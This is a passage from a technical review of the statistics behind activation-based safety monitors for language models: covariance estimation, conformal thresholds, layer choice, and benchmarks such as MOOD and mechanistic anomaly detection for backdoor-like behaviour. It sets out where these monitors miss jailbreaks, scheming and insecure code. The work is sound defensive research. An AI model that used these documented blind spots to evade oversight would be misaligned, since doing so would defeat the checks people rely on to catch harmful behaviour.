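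The damage depends on how the developer combines tokens. Suppose a coordinate is 400 at the first token of each 100-token prompt and near zero elsewhere. If every token counts as an example, the coordinate's variance is about 1,584, and an ordinary token displaced by 5 along it adds only 0.016 to D². The detector therefore barely responds to changes in that direction. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in image detectors, where outlying training examples inflate the covariance and hide new outliers that lie in the same direction.

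If the developer instead averages activations over the tokens of a prompt, the coordinate becomes 400 divided by the number of tokens. It is 8 for a 50-token prompt and 0.8 for a 500-token prompt, so the detector partly measures prompt length. AdaptiveGuard averages a GPT-2 model's activations over all tokens, and *Model Internal Sleuthing* found large values in GPT-2 models too, so AdaptiveGuard's scores may partly depend on prompt length.

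Normalising activations to unit length can make the problem of extreme coordinates worse. If one coordinate of a 2,048-dimensional activation is 400 and the rest are around 1, the length is about 403, and dividing by it shrinks the other coordinates to nearly zero. Developers should therefore leave out the first token, or clip extreme coordinates, before they normalise. Chakraborty and colleagues clipped the five highest-variance coordinates at three standard deviations and found that their ranking of models by effective rank did not change, but they did not test detection.

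### Tokens from the same prompt

A developer can turn 200 prompts of 500 tokens each into 100,000 activations, which appears to give γ = 0.04. But tokens in the same prompt share a topic, a style and much of their context. If T is the number of tokens per prompt and κ is the correlation between two tokens of the same prompt, the variance of the estimated mean is larger than for independent tokens by the factor

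1 + (T − 1)κ.

With T = 500 and κ = 0.3, this factor is about 151, so the 100,000 activations estimate the mean about as precisely as 660 independent ones would. Longer prompts hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 200/0.3, or about 667. Doubling the number of prompts doubles the effective sample size.

The effect on the covariance is harder to notice. Each activation is the sum of the overall mean, a deviation shared by all tokens in its prompt, and a token-specific deviation. The data contain only 200 shared deviations. Once centered, these sum to zero, so they span at most 199 dimensions, however many tokens each prompt has. The token-specific deviations span all 4,096 dimensions, so S has full rank and none of the zero eigenvalues that normally indicate too few examples.

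Suppose Σ = I, the shared part accounts for 30% of the variance in every direction, and the tokens are otherwise independent. The shared deviations have no component in at least 3,897 directions, and in those directions S has a variance of about 0.7 instead of 1. Harmless tokens from new prompts then score about 5,800 on average. A developer who treated the 100,000 tokens as independent would expect an average of 4,271 from the F law and set the 1% cutoff at about 4,500. The detector would then flag practically every token of every new prompt. Leaving out one token at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because the other 499 tokens of its prompt remain in the fit.

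The developer has to leave out whole prompts, and an extension of the earlier identity makes this cheap. Let X hold the T deviations of one prompt as columns and let H = XᵀS⁻¹X, with the divisor n in S. Treating the mean as known, the scores that these tokens would get if the fit had excluded their prompt are the diagonal entries of

H(I − H/n)⁻¹.

This takes one T by T inversion per prompt, and with T = 1 it reduces to the leave-one-out formula.

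Paraphrases and shared templates also reduce the effective number of independent prompts. If 1,000 prompts come from 20 templates with 50 variants each, and the correlation within a template is 0.5, they estimate the mean about as precisely as 39 independent prompts would. The observed variation between templates spans at most 19 dimensions, so a harmless prompt from a new template can fall outside them and look like an attack.

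Dependence also complicates methods that use the Marchenko–Pastur law as a noise baseline, such as the hallucination detector of Ettori and colleagues. The law requires independent tokens, but the consecutive tokens in the detector's window are not independent.

### Classes with different spreads

A pooled covariance assumes that all classes have the same spread. When they don't, the detector's false alarm rate can be far too low for one class and far too high for another. Suppose a detector flags inputs far from both class means as unfamiliar, as AdaptiveGuard does. The classes are equally large, but harmful activations have 10% more variance than harmless ones in every direction. With known covariances and d = 4,096, scores measured from the correct mean average 3,901 for harmless inputs and 4,291 for familiar harmful ones. At the chi-squared cutoff of 4,309, the detector flags about one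 in a million harmless inputs and 42% of familiar harmful inputs.

The same happens between kinds of harmless input, such as code and conversation. If two equally common kinds differ in variance by 10%, a threshold that gives 1% false alarms overall will give about 2% for the higher-variance kind and almost none for the other. Müller and Hein saw this unevenness in SwinV2-B, where the familiar images that their detector wrongly rejected came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. After normalisation, they came from 728.

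LDA is much less sensitive because it measures variance along a single direction. In the first example, if the harmless class had the larger variance, a cutoff based on the pooled variance would raise the false alarm rate only from 1% to 1.15%.

In *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025) tested the equal-covariance assumption on the ImageNet features of a vision transformer. They reduced the features to 128 dimensions and measured the distance between the covariances of every pair of classes. These distances were systematically larger than those between simulated sample covariances that differed only through Gaussian sampling error. Variation in the length of feature vectors within a class would also increase the distances, so the test doesn't separate unequal covariances from non-Gaussian data.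 However, they found that a class with above-average variance in one direction tended to have it in nearly all directions, the pattern that hurts a distance detector most.

Fitting a separate covariance for each class is risky. Linderman and colleagues shrank each class's estimate towards the pooled covariance and learned the amount of shrinkage from the data. Compared with the relative distance, this raised the AUROC for outliers similar to the familiar data from 89.8% to 90.6% on CIFAR-10, which had about ten images per dimension in each class. On ImageNet, which had fewer than two, it lowered the AUROC from 80.0% to 70.7%. A diagonal covariance with one extra scale factor per class reached 81.0%, but it did worse than the pooled model on less similar outliers.

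With a few hundred examples per class, a safety team can't compare two covariances entry by entry, but it can compare their overall scale:

1. Fit a pooled covariance, with a ridge if necessary, to half of each class, using equal numbers from both.
2. Score the other half of each class by the distance from its own class mean, and take the ratio of the two average scores.
3. Subtract the class means, shuffle the class labels of whole prompts many times, and repeat the calculation to see how large a ratio arises by chance.

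With 100 held-out prompts per class and a 10% variation in length, each average has a standard error of about 2%, so a 10% difference in variance would usually be visible. The test misses covariances that differ in shape but give the same average score.

### Checking the fit

A quantile plot of held-out distances reveals many of these problems. The developer sorts the scores of harmless prompts that were not used in the fit and plots them against the matching quantiles of the F distribution. Independent Gaussian data lie on the diagonal. A line above and parallel to the diagonal suggests dependent training examples or a change in the kind of input since the fit. A line steeper than the diagonal suggests variation in length. In the earlier example with known Σ, it would be about nine times as steep as the diagonal.

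Plotting single coordinates is a much weaker check. Müller and Hein found heavy tails this way, but activation lengths varied strongly in their networks. If R varies by only 10%, each coordinate has a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of about 3.12, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. The coordinates would look Gaussian even though the spread of D² is nine times too large.

A second check is to split the prompts into two halves, fit a detector to each, and correlate their scores on new harmless prompts. For independent Gaussian data without a ridge, the expected correlation is 1 − γ, where γ is calculated for one half of the data. It would be 0.5 for halves of 8,192 examples at d = 4,096. A much lower value suggests that the examples are not independent. A higher value can also indicate a problem, since if the lengths of the activations vary by 10%, the correlation would be about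 0.99 because both detectors would mostly be measuring length. Plotting the scores against activation length would show this.

To estimate the uncertainty of a measured false alarm rate, a developer can keep the detector fixed and resample the held-out prompts with replacement, keeping all tokens of a prompt together. Resampling single tokens would make the rate look far too precise. This method is less suitable for the prompts used to fit the detector. A resample of 200 prompts contains only about 126 different ones, which lowers the maximum rank of the variation between prompts from 199 to about 125 and makes the detector look less stable than it is. Splitting the prompts into halves also reduces the sample, but the formula 1 − γ accounts for that.

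## Thresholds set on held-out data

A developer can set a valid threshold without knowing the distribution of D² by using the scores of harmless inputs held out of the fit. The exact rule comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that derive statistical guarantees from ranks. The rule doesn't assume Gaussian data, so it works where the chi-squared threshold and the F law fail.

### The rule and its guarantee

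The developer fits the detector on n examples and then freezes every part of it, including the ridge and the choice of layer. The next step is to score a calibration set of m harmless examples that played no part in the fit. A new input with score s then gets the p-value

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s) / (m + 1),

and the detector flags it if p ≤ α. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study this rule for outlier detection with any scoring method. With m = 200 and α = 5%, an input triggers an alarm if at most nine calibration scores reach its own, so the threshold is the tenth-highest calibration score.

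If the new input is harmless and comes from the same population as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to have any of the 201 possible ranks. An alarm requires a rank in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/201, or just under 5%. Ties can only lower this probability. Formally, the calibration examples and the new harmless input must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution, and independent draws from one population meet this requirement.

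The argument holds no matter how poor the covariance estimate is. In the running example, with d = 4,096 and n = 8,192, estimation error doubles the scores of new harmless inputs, but it doubles the calibration scores too, so the 1% threshold is near the correct value. With 1,000 prompts and the tiny ridge of 0.00001, the threshold would be above 310 million, but the false alarm rate would still be right.

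The rule doesn't improve detection, because it leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged and so can't recover the power lost to covariance estimation. A detector can also turn out to be too weak to use once its threshold is set correctly. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rate emails for phishing and aimed for 1% false alarms. For Claude Sonnet 4, a threshold tuned on validation data gave 4.0% false alarms on test emails, while the conformal threshold gave 0.8% and reduced recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. GPT-4o had used only ten distinct scores, so the nearest cutoff that met the target was much stricter than necessary. Mahalanobis distances rarely tie, so they avoid this loss.

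A detector with two familiar classes can use a separate calibration set for each. *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure that gives an input one p-value per class and labels it unfamiliar only if every p-value is at most α. This keeps the false alarm rate for each class at or below α and prevents the uneven rates that a shared cutoff produces when the classes have different spreads.

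### Sampling error in the false alarm rate

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) emphasises that this guarantee doesn't limit how often a single set produces a threshold with too many false alarms. For continuous scores, if the threshold is the r-th highest of m calibration scores, the actual false alarm rate follows a Beta(r, m + 1 − r) distribution.

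With m = 200 and α = 5%, this is Beta(10, 191), which has a mean of 5.0% and a standard deviation of 1.5%. About 95% of calibration sets give an actual rate between 2.4% and 8.4%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance as α(1 − α)/(m + 2), which leads to these standard deviations in percentage points:

| Calibration examples m | Target 5% | Target 1% | Target 0.1% |
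|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 | 0.98 | no alarms possible |
| 200 | 1.5 | 0.70 | no alarms possible |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 25,000 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

With m calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so a target rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 examples. With exactly 999, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and there is a 5% chance that the actual rate is at least three times the target.

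*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes. In its example, with a 10% error target, 1,000 examples typically give an actual error rate between 8% and 12%. Stricter targets need more data, because with m examples the standard deviation of the error rate is about 1/√(αm) times the target α. Keeping the standard deviation to a fifth of the target takes about 2,500 examples at 1% and 25,000 at 0.1%.

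With small sets, rounding can also push the average rate below the target. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives this gap, which can be almost 1/(m + 1). With 198 examples and a 1% target, the average rate is 0.5%, and one more example raises it to exactly 1%.

A developer who wants assurance about their particular calibration set can choose a stricter threshold. With m = 200, using the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth gives at least 95% confidence that the actual false-positive rate is below 5%. The average rate then falls to 2.5%, and the detector catches fewer attacks. Bates and colleagues develop a stronger guarantee that holds for all thresholds at once.

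### Splitting scarce data

Every example used for calibration is unavailable for the fit. Suppose a developer has 10,000 independent harmless prompts at d = 4,096 and wants a 1% false alarm rate. For Gaussian activations, the factor √(1 − γ) gives the share of the distance score's separation that survives covariance estimation:

| Calibration m | Fit n | Separation kept | Standard deviation of the false alarm rate |
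|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9,800 | 76% | 0.70 points |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 74% | 0.31 points |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 70% | 0.22 points |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 43% | 0.14 points |

Increasing the calibration set from 200 to 1,000 prompts reduces separation only slightly and more than halves the error in the rate. An even split is a poor choice here because it brings n close to d. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) recommends using the smallest calibration set that makes the rate stable enough, which here means one or two thousand prompts.

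With only a few hundred prompts, any split leaves noticeably fewer examples for fitting the detector and for setting the threshold. Leave-one-out scores let every example serve both purposes, and the identity given earlier makes them quick to compute. The conformal guarantee no longer holds exactly, because the deployed detector is fitted on n examples while each calibration score comes from a detector fitted on n − 1. The difference is negligible when removing one example barely changes the scores. In the running example, removing one changes the average harmless score by about 1, against a standard deviation of 256. Without a ridge, the change can be very large when n is barely above d.

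Cross-fitting divides the data into, for example, five parts and scores each part with a detector fitted to the other four. It suits pipelines that have no quick way to compute leave-one-out scores, but the developer mustn't apply a threshold set from the pooled scores to a final detector refitted on all the data. With 10,000 prompts, each of the five detectors is fitted to 8,000, and new harmless inputs score about 8,390 on average. Under a detector fitted to all 10,000, they average about 6,940, with a standard deviation of 200, so their scores would almost never reach the pooled threshold. The developer should instead keep all five detectors and compare a new input's score under each one with that detector's calibration scores. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2024) presents such methods as a compromise between calibrating on a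 separate set, which is fast, and full conformal prediction, which uses data more efficiently.

Full conformal prediction adds the new input to the training set, refits the detector, and ranks the new input's score among all n + 1 training scores. This gives the exact guarantee without setting any data aside. Refitting is usually too slow, but a Mahalanobis detector needs only a simple update of its inverse covariance matrix. At d = 4,096 and n = 10,000, this takes about 60 million multiplications per input, far fewer than an eight-billion-parameter model needs for one token. When n is below d, the covariance matrix needs a ridge term, because otherwise all the training scores tie.

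### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, a method Min and colleagues published in April 2026, is an example of how leave-one-out calibration can miss its target false alarm rate. The detector scores the change in activations between adjacent layers with a diagonal covariance, then combines the layer scores using a Ledoit–Wolf covariance. It is fitted on 200 clean examples, and its threshold is the 90th percentile of the leave-one-out scores of those same examples, for a target false alarm rate of 10%.

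In the backdoor tests, the average false alarm rate on each of four models was between 12.5% and 15.7%, and the rate exceeded 10% in 53 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attack. The detector caught most attacks at these rates. The average share of attacks that still succeeded was between 0.7% and 4.2%, excluding two models that misbehaved even on clean inputs. This share would be somewhat higher at a true 10% false alarm rate.

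Min and colleagues attribute the excess to finite-sample variance. This is plausible for a single combination, since 200 calibration examples and about 200 test prompts together give a standard deviation of about 3 points. But random error should put roughly as many combinations below the target as above it, unless they share the same prompts, which would tend to push their errors in the same direction.

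The calibration procedure could also contribute. For each left-out example, Min and colleagues refit only the final Ledoit–Wolf step. The mean and variance of each coordinate still come from all 200 examples, including the one left out, so its score is too low. For Gaussian data, the squared distance computed from these variances would be about 2% larger for a new input than for a training example. This bias would raise the false alarm rate, but Min and colleagues don't measure by how much. Using the plain 90th percentile instead of the conformal rank adds at most half a percentage point to the false alarm rate.

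### Calibration data that differ from real traffic

Exchangeability is the hardest condition to meet in deployment. Min and colleagues found that calibration on general instructions did not transfer to email or coding questions, so they recalibrated for each.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured such a failure. One detector they tested, MTK, compares a prompt's activations at each layer with stored harmless and malicious examples. They set its threshold for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied it to harmless prompts from real users. The false alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2% on four models, while chance alone would explain rates up to about 9%. Calibration sets of the same size drawn from real-user prompts gave lower rates, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number. MTK's stored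 examples also included other Dolly prompts, so the calibration prompts probably resembled the stored examples unusually closely.

Recalibrating on real-user prompts brought the false alarm rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%. Average detection over twelve families of jailbreak then fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. For one family on Llama-2, detection rose from 11% to 100% as the false alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. The sampling error of a 200-example calibration set covers much of that increase in the false alarm rate, so the random draw of calibration examples could determine whether a detector detects nearly all of an attack family or almost none of it.

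A probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) had a threshold meant to block 1% of a general instruction corpus, but it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark. The total variation distance between calibration and deployment inputs limits this kind of increase. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If the distance is ε and the target rate is α, the average false alarm rate is at most α + ε. This bound is weak for strict targets, since ε = 5% allows the false alarm rate to reach 6% when the target is 1%.

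Undetected attacks in the calibration set cause the opposite error. If 20 of 1,000 supposedly harmless prompts are attacks, and they have the 20 highest scores, the threshold for a 1% target is the tenth-highest attack score. About half of similar attacks would then get through.

### The MOOD benchmark

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether detectors of unusual inputs help to catch kinds of misbehaviour that a safety classifier was not trained on. Commercial classifiers have been trained on most known failures, so the researchers trained their own classifier, or guard model, on 85,164 conversations that excluded certain failures, and tested it on seven sets of those failures. The sets include jailbreaks, extreme sycophancy, scheming, insecure code and lying about the results of software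 tools. The benchmark is called MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

They tried four types of detector. The first type takes the highest score from five guard models, and the second uses perplexity. The third is a Gaussian detector that computes the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's final-layer activations from those of safe training conversations. The fourth asks an instruction-tuned model how uncertain it is about the conversation. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, with recall averaged over the seven sets:

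| Monitor | Recall on unseen failures | False alarms on harmless Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Five guard models | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| Guard + uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| Guard + perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard + perplexity + Mahalanobis | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis, with 20 Swahili examples in the fit | 44.8% | 7.6% |

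All the recall figures are for a 1% false alarm rate on 2,160 safe conversations from the same distribution as the training data. Feng and colleagues set the threshold on those conversations, so the 1% holds by construction. On new conversations of the same kind, the false alarm rate would have a sampling error of about 0.2 percentage points.

The Swahili test used machine translations of safe conversations, and the combination with the highest recall flagged 98.4% of them. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the Gaussian fit reduced false alarms to 7.6% without lowering recall. It is encouraging that so few examples helped this much, but 7.6% is still well above the target, and the developer has to know which kind of harmless input is missing.

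The gain in recall is also modest. With a 2% false-alarm rate, the guard model alone reaches 44.1% recall, almost as high as the guard model combined with both detectors at 1%. At 0.5%, the combination reaches 35.5%, compared with 33.7% for the guard model alone. Most of the improvement at 1% comes from jailbreaks, where recall rises from 46.3% to 70.0%, and from scheming, where it rises from 37.1% to 51.4%. Every method catches less than 2% of the insecure code.

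### When harm is rare

Even if a detector's false alarm rate is truly 1%, nearly all the alarms that reviewers see can be false when harmful inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is harmful and the detector catches 90% of harmful inputs. Among a million inputs, 100 are harmful, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless inputs. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9%, are real.

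For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009% with no loss of detection. A conformal threshold that strict needs more than 11,000 calibration examples. How often harm occurs therefore matters as much as the detector. Bista and colleagues report that 78% of alarms from their best email classifier would be real if 2% of emails were malicious. If one email in 10,000 were malicious, the same recall and false alarm rate would make fewer than 2% of alarms real. Such a detector can still help as a first filter if a second check of the flagged inputs takes few resources.

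### Testing batches of inputs

A monitor can also test many inputs together. It can use a two-sample test to check whether a batch of recent activations comes from the same distribution as a harmless reference set. Averaging over the batch can reveal a shift too small to detect in any single input.

Suppose each attack raises a detector's score by one standard deviation. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detector catches about 9% of these attacks when it scores prompts one at a time. If an account sends 100 prompts and half are attacks, its average score rises by about five standard errors, which is easy to detect. If attacks make up one in 10,000 inputs across all traffic, detecting a shift of three standard errors in the average takes about 900 million inputs and an even larger reference set. Averaging is therefore most useful when the developer can group inputs by user or session, since an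 attacker who refines a jailbreak over many attempts puts many attacks in the same group.

Batch tests need their own calibration. Fisher's method combines p-values on the assumption that they are independent, but conformal p-values share the errors of one calibration set. Bates and colleagues prove that, for large samples and a nominal 5% false alarm rate, the average rate is 20.5% when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set. When the two are the same size, their formula gives about 12%. A corrected critical value brings the average rate back to 5%.

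*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (ICML 2026) applies a calibrated test to a language model's hidden states and needs only an attack-free reference set. On a collection of Llama 3 jailbreaks, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. A new group of harmless users can also change the distribution and set off an alarm. The method identifies the features that distinguish the batch, so a reviewer can use them to check whether an attack caused the alarm.

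## Instability across layers

A developer can fit the same detector at any layer of a 32-layer model, and the results can differ widely between layers. The layers may encode different information, or they may encode the same information but differ in how much estimation error affects the detector. The differences in measured performance may also be chance, which matters most when the developer tries every layer and keeps the best one. More training examples reduce only the estimation error, and more validation examples reduce only the role of chance.

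### Agreement between two fits at one layer

The natural baseline is how well a detector agrees with itself after refitting. Suppose a developer fits LDA twice at one layer, on two independent samples of n examples with equal class sizes. For Gaussian data, the two directions w₁ and w₂ have an expected cosine of about

(1 − γ)Δ² / (Δ² + 4γ),

where the cosine is w₁ᵀΣw₂ divided by √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂). Using the true covariance Σ in this way makes the cosine equal to the correlation between the two detectors' scores on new harmless inputs. The term 4γ is noise in the class means, and the factor 1 − γ comes from inverting S.

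| Distance between classes Δ | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

A layer with weaker separation is less stable at the same n, because Δ² is smaller while the noise stays the same. This instability strongly affects which harmless prompts a detector flags. If two detectors each have a false alarm rate of exactly 1% and their scores correlate at 0.41, the second flags about 9% of the harmless prompts that the first flags. At a correlation of 0.93, it flags about 60% of them.

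Agreement between refits also shows how much accuracy the detector loses. The cosine between each fitted direction and the ideal direction is the square root of the value in the table, and the LDA error formula given earlier is Φ(−Δ/2) with Δ multiplied by this cosine. If the correlation between refits is 0.41, the detector performs as if the classes were only 64% as far apart as they are.

The eigenvalues of Σ don't appear in the formula, so they affect stability only if the developer adds a ridge or shrinkage. The Ledoit–Wolf weight in the earlier examples ranged from 0.002 to 1 depending on the eigenvalues, so the same method can shrink one layer's covariance estimate heavily and leave another's almost unchanged.

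A developer can use refits to tell estimation error from real differences between layers. The developer splits the training data into halves, fits a detector at layer 12 on one half and at layer 20 on the other, and correlates their scores on new harmless prompts. Fitting each layer on both halves and correlating the two sets of scores gives that layer's self-correlation. If the ideal detectors at the two layers would give identical scores, the correlation between layers should be about the geometric mean of the two self-correlations. For example, if both self-correlations are 0.41, a correlation of 0.40 between the layers would mean that nearly all their disagreement is estimation error, while 0.10 would imply that even the ideal scores correlate at only about 0.24. Fitting both layers on the same half would invalidate the test because their errors would be related.

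### Stability bought with shrinkage

Full shrinkage towards a multiple of the identity replaces the LDA direction with the difference between the class means. If Σ is a multiple of the identity, this removes the factor 1 − γ and raises the expected cosine at Δ = 3 and γ = 0.5 from 0.41 to 0.82, with no drawback. For any other Σ, the direction is stable but usually wrong, and more data does not correct it. Partial shrinkage is a compromise between the LDA direction and the difference between the means.

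High agreement is weak evidence of a good detector, because a random direction chosen once and never refitted would have a cosine of exactly 1. The mean difference avoids the noise of inverting a covariance, but it did much worse than LDA with shrinkage in the hallucination study described earlier.

### HERALD's reported cosines

The HERALD detector tracks a prompt's cosine with an LDA direction from layer to layer, so it depends on stable directions. Mohammad and Bayazıt fitted the directions on five random 80/20 splits and report average pairwise cosines between 0.972 and 0.994 for layers 4, 8, 16, 24 and 32 of four models. They conclude that LDA finds a stable population direction instead of fitting sampling noise.

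The splits don't support that conclusion, because they come from one dataset. Two random 80% samples share about 80% of their examples, so they also share much of their noise. If f is the shared fraction, the expected cosine for LDA without shrinkage becomes

(1 − γ)(Δ² + 4γf) / ((1 − fγ)(Δ² + 4γ)).

At Δ = 3 and f = 0.8, this cosine is 0.80 for γ = 0.5, where independent samples would give 0.41. A cosine of 0.97 requires γ of about 0.1, or 41,000 examples at d = 4,096. Independent samples of that size would give a cosine of 0.86, and would need about 195,000 examples to reach 0.97. Mohammad and Bayazıt don't state how many examples the splits contained.

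They also used Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which raises agreement, and the ordinary cosine, which can be misleading when variances differ. Suppose harmless activations have variance 100 along one axis and 1 along another. The directions (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.98, but w₁ᵀΣw₂ is zero, so their scores on harmless inputs are uncorrelated. This could happen in a layer where one direction carries most of the variance.

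The pattern across layers is still informative. In all four models the lowest cosine is at layer 4, as the formula predicts if early layers separate the classes less well. HERALD's own results suggest that they do:

| Layers used | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early third | 80.4 | 79.9 | 83.2 |
| Middle third | 84.2 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| Late third | 84.9 | 83.8 | 88.0 |
| Best single layer | 85.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
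| Best eight layers | 85.9 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| All layers | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

Using all layers beats the best single layer by 0.8 to 1.3 F1 points, and eight layers recover about half or more of that gain. In a separate breakdown for OLMo2, the gap is 1.0 point when both averages cover the same seven benchmarks, ranging from 0.2 on a set of blunt harmful requests to 1.9 on a set of elaborate jailbreaks. The breakdown's reported averages differ by 1.8 points, but the all-layer average includes an eighth benchmark.

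### Layers that encode different things

Some of the variation between layers is clearly real. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Gaussian classifier for harmful prompts at every layer and learned a weight for each layer. The weights were concentrated in the middle layers of Mistral and the final layers of OLMo2. HERALD's table shows the same pattern, with the middle third of layers ahead on Mistral and the late third ahead on OLMo2. Both studies trained on the WildGuardMix dataset, so the pattern may not hold for other data.

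The useful layers may also depend on the kind of harm. Mohammad and Bayazıt recorded the first layer at which a prompt's cosine with the harmful direction exceeded a fixed threshold. On Llama-8B, the average was layer 7 for jailbreaks, 14 for direct harmful requests and 19 for social stereotypes. A developer who chose a layer using only jailbreaks could pick one where prompts involving other harms have not yet crossed the threshold.

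EleutherAI ran a broader test on language models it had fine-tuned to answer correctly when a prompt contained one set of names ("Alice" and similar) and to follow an unreliable rule when it contained another ("Bob" and similar). The researchers fitted a Gaussian to each layer's activations on easy Alice prompts. They then tested whether the detector could recognise Bob prompts among hard questions with names that were not in the fitting data. This task is called mechanistic anomaly detection because the aim is to find unusual internal processing without assuming its cause.

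Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, extended the work from Mistral 7B to Llama 3.1 8B. The table combines results from the two reports for the Mahalanobis distance:

| Model and task | Average AUROC of single layers | AUROC of combined layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, multiplication | 0.869 | 1.000 |
| Mistral, hemisphere of a city | 0.821 | 0.988 |
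| Mistral, population of a city | 0.635 | 1.000 |
| Mistral, natural language inference | 0.546 | 0.568 |
| Llama, multiplication | 0.936 | 1.000 |
| Llama, population of a city | 0.504 | 0.491 |
| Llama, sentiment | 0.532 | 0.541 |

Combining layers helped a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on others. On the inference task, Mistral seems to have processed the two kinds of prompt differently, because a Mahalanobis distance computed on each attention head's estimated effect on the answer, instead of on activations, reached 0.908. Johnston and colleagues report 0.726 for the activation detector at layer 25, but its average over single layers was close to chance, so including the weaker layers probably diluted the signal.

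Llama's failures on population and sentiment are more worrying, because the model had learned the unreliable behaviour on both tasks. EleutherAI found the results discouraging and gave the work lower priority. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may suit low-stakes uses, but that none worked across all models and tasks. The single-layer figures are also uncertain. For Mistral on the population task, the paper reports an average of 0.867, while the earlier report gives 0.635.

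To explain the differences between layers, EleutherAI measured s, the squared distance between the Alice and Bob means divided by the total variance of the activations. No detector did well at layers where s was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. A small s also makes the estimated mean difference less stable. When the mean difference is estimated from two independent samples of n examples each, with equal classes, the ordinary cosine between the two estimates is about s/(s + 4/n). With 1,000 examples per sample, the cosine is about 0.71 at s = 0.01 and 0.96 at s = 0.1.

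Estimation error probably contributed, since EleutherAI describes its datasets as small compared with the number of dimensions. But Johnston and colleagues also tried the local outlier factor, which doesn't invert a covariance. Across tasks and layers, its AUROC correlated at 0.97 with that of the Mahalanobis distance. If errors in S had caused most of the variation, the two methods should have disagreed more. However, the correlation includes differences between tasks, so correlations within each task would be more convincing.

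### The best of 32 layers

Choosing the layer with the highest validation score inflates the detector's apparent performance, just as choosing the best number of principal components does. Suppose a developer has 50 harmful and 50 harmless validation examples, and every layer has a true AUROC of 0.90. A standard formula gives each measured AUROC a standard error of about 0.032. The highest of 32 independent normal values lies about 2.07 standard deviations above their mean on average. All layers process the same validation prompts, so their errors are correlated, which reduces the bias to roughly

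2.07 × 0.032 × √(1 − r),

where r is the correlation between the errors at any two layers. At r = 0.8 the bias is about 0.03, so the best layer appears to have an AUROC of 0.93. With independent errors the bias would be about twice as large. Real layers don't all have the same r, since neighbours resemble each other more than distant layers do, but the calculation shows that a lead of 0.03 over a typical layer could be entirely due to chance.

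The effect is larger for weak detectors. If no layer contained signal, the standard error would be 0.058, and the best layer would have an apparent AUROC of about 0.55 at r = 0.8. With 1,000 validation examples in each class, the bias at a true AUROC of 0.90 falls below 0.01.

Nested selection removes the bias from the reported figure. The developer sets aside an outer test fold, chooses the layer by cross-validation on the remaining data, and uses the outer fold only to measure the result. Repeating this for each fold estimates the performance of the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. Nested selection doesn't improve the choice itself. If different folds select layers far apart, there is too little validation data to support a choice.

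The hallucination study had enough data to make choosing the best layer fairly safe. Lee, Seo and Lim trained penalised logistic regression at every layer. The best layer for Qwen was 18 on all three datasets. For Mistral it was 16 on TruthfulQA and 14 on the other two, and for Llama it was 14 on TruthfulQA and 12 and 13 on the other two. With at least 4,135 examples per dataset, a stricter nested procedure changed the estimates by at most 0.010.

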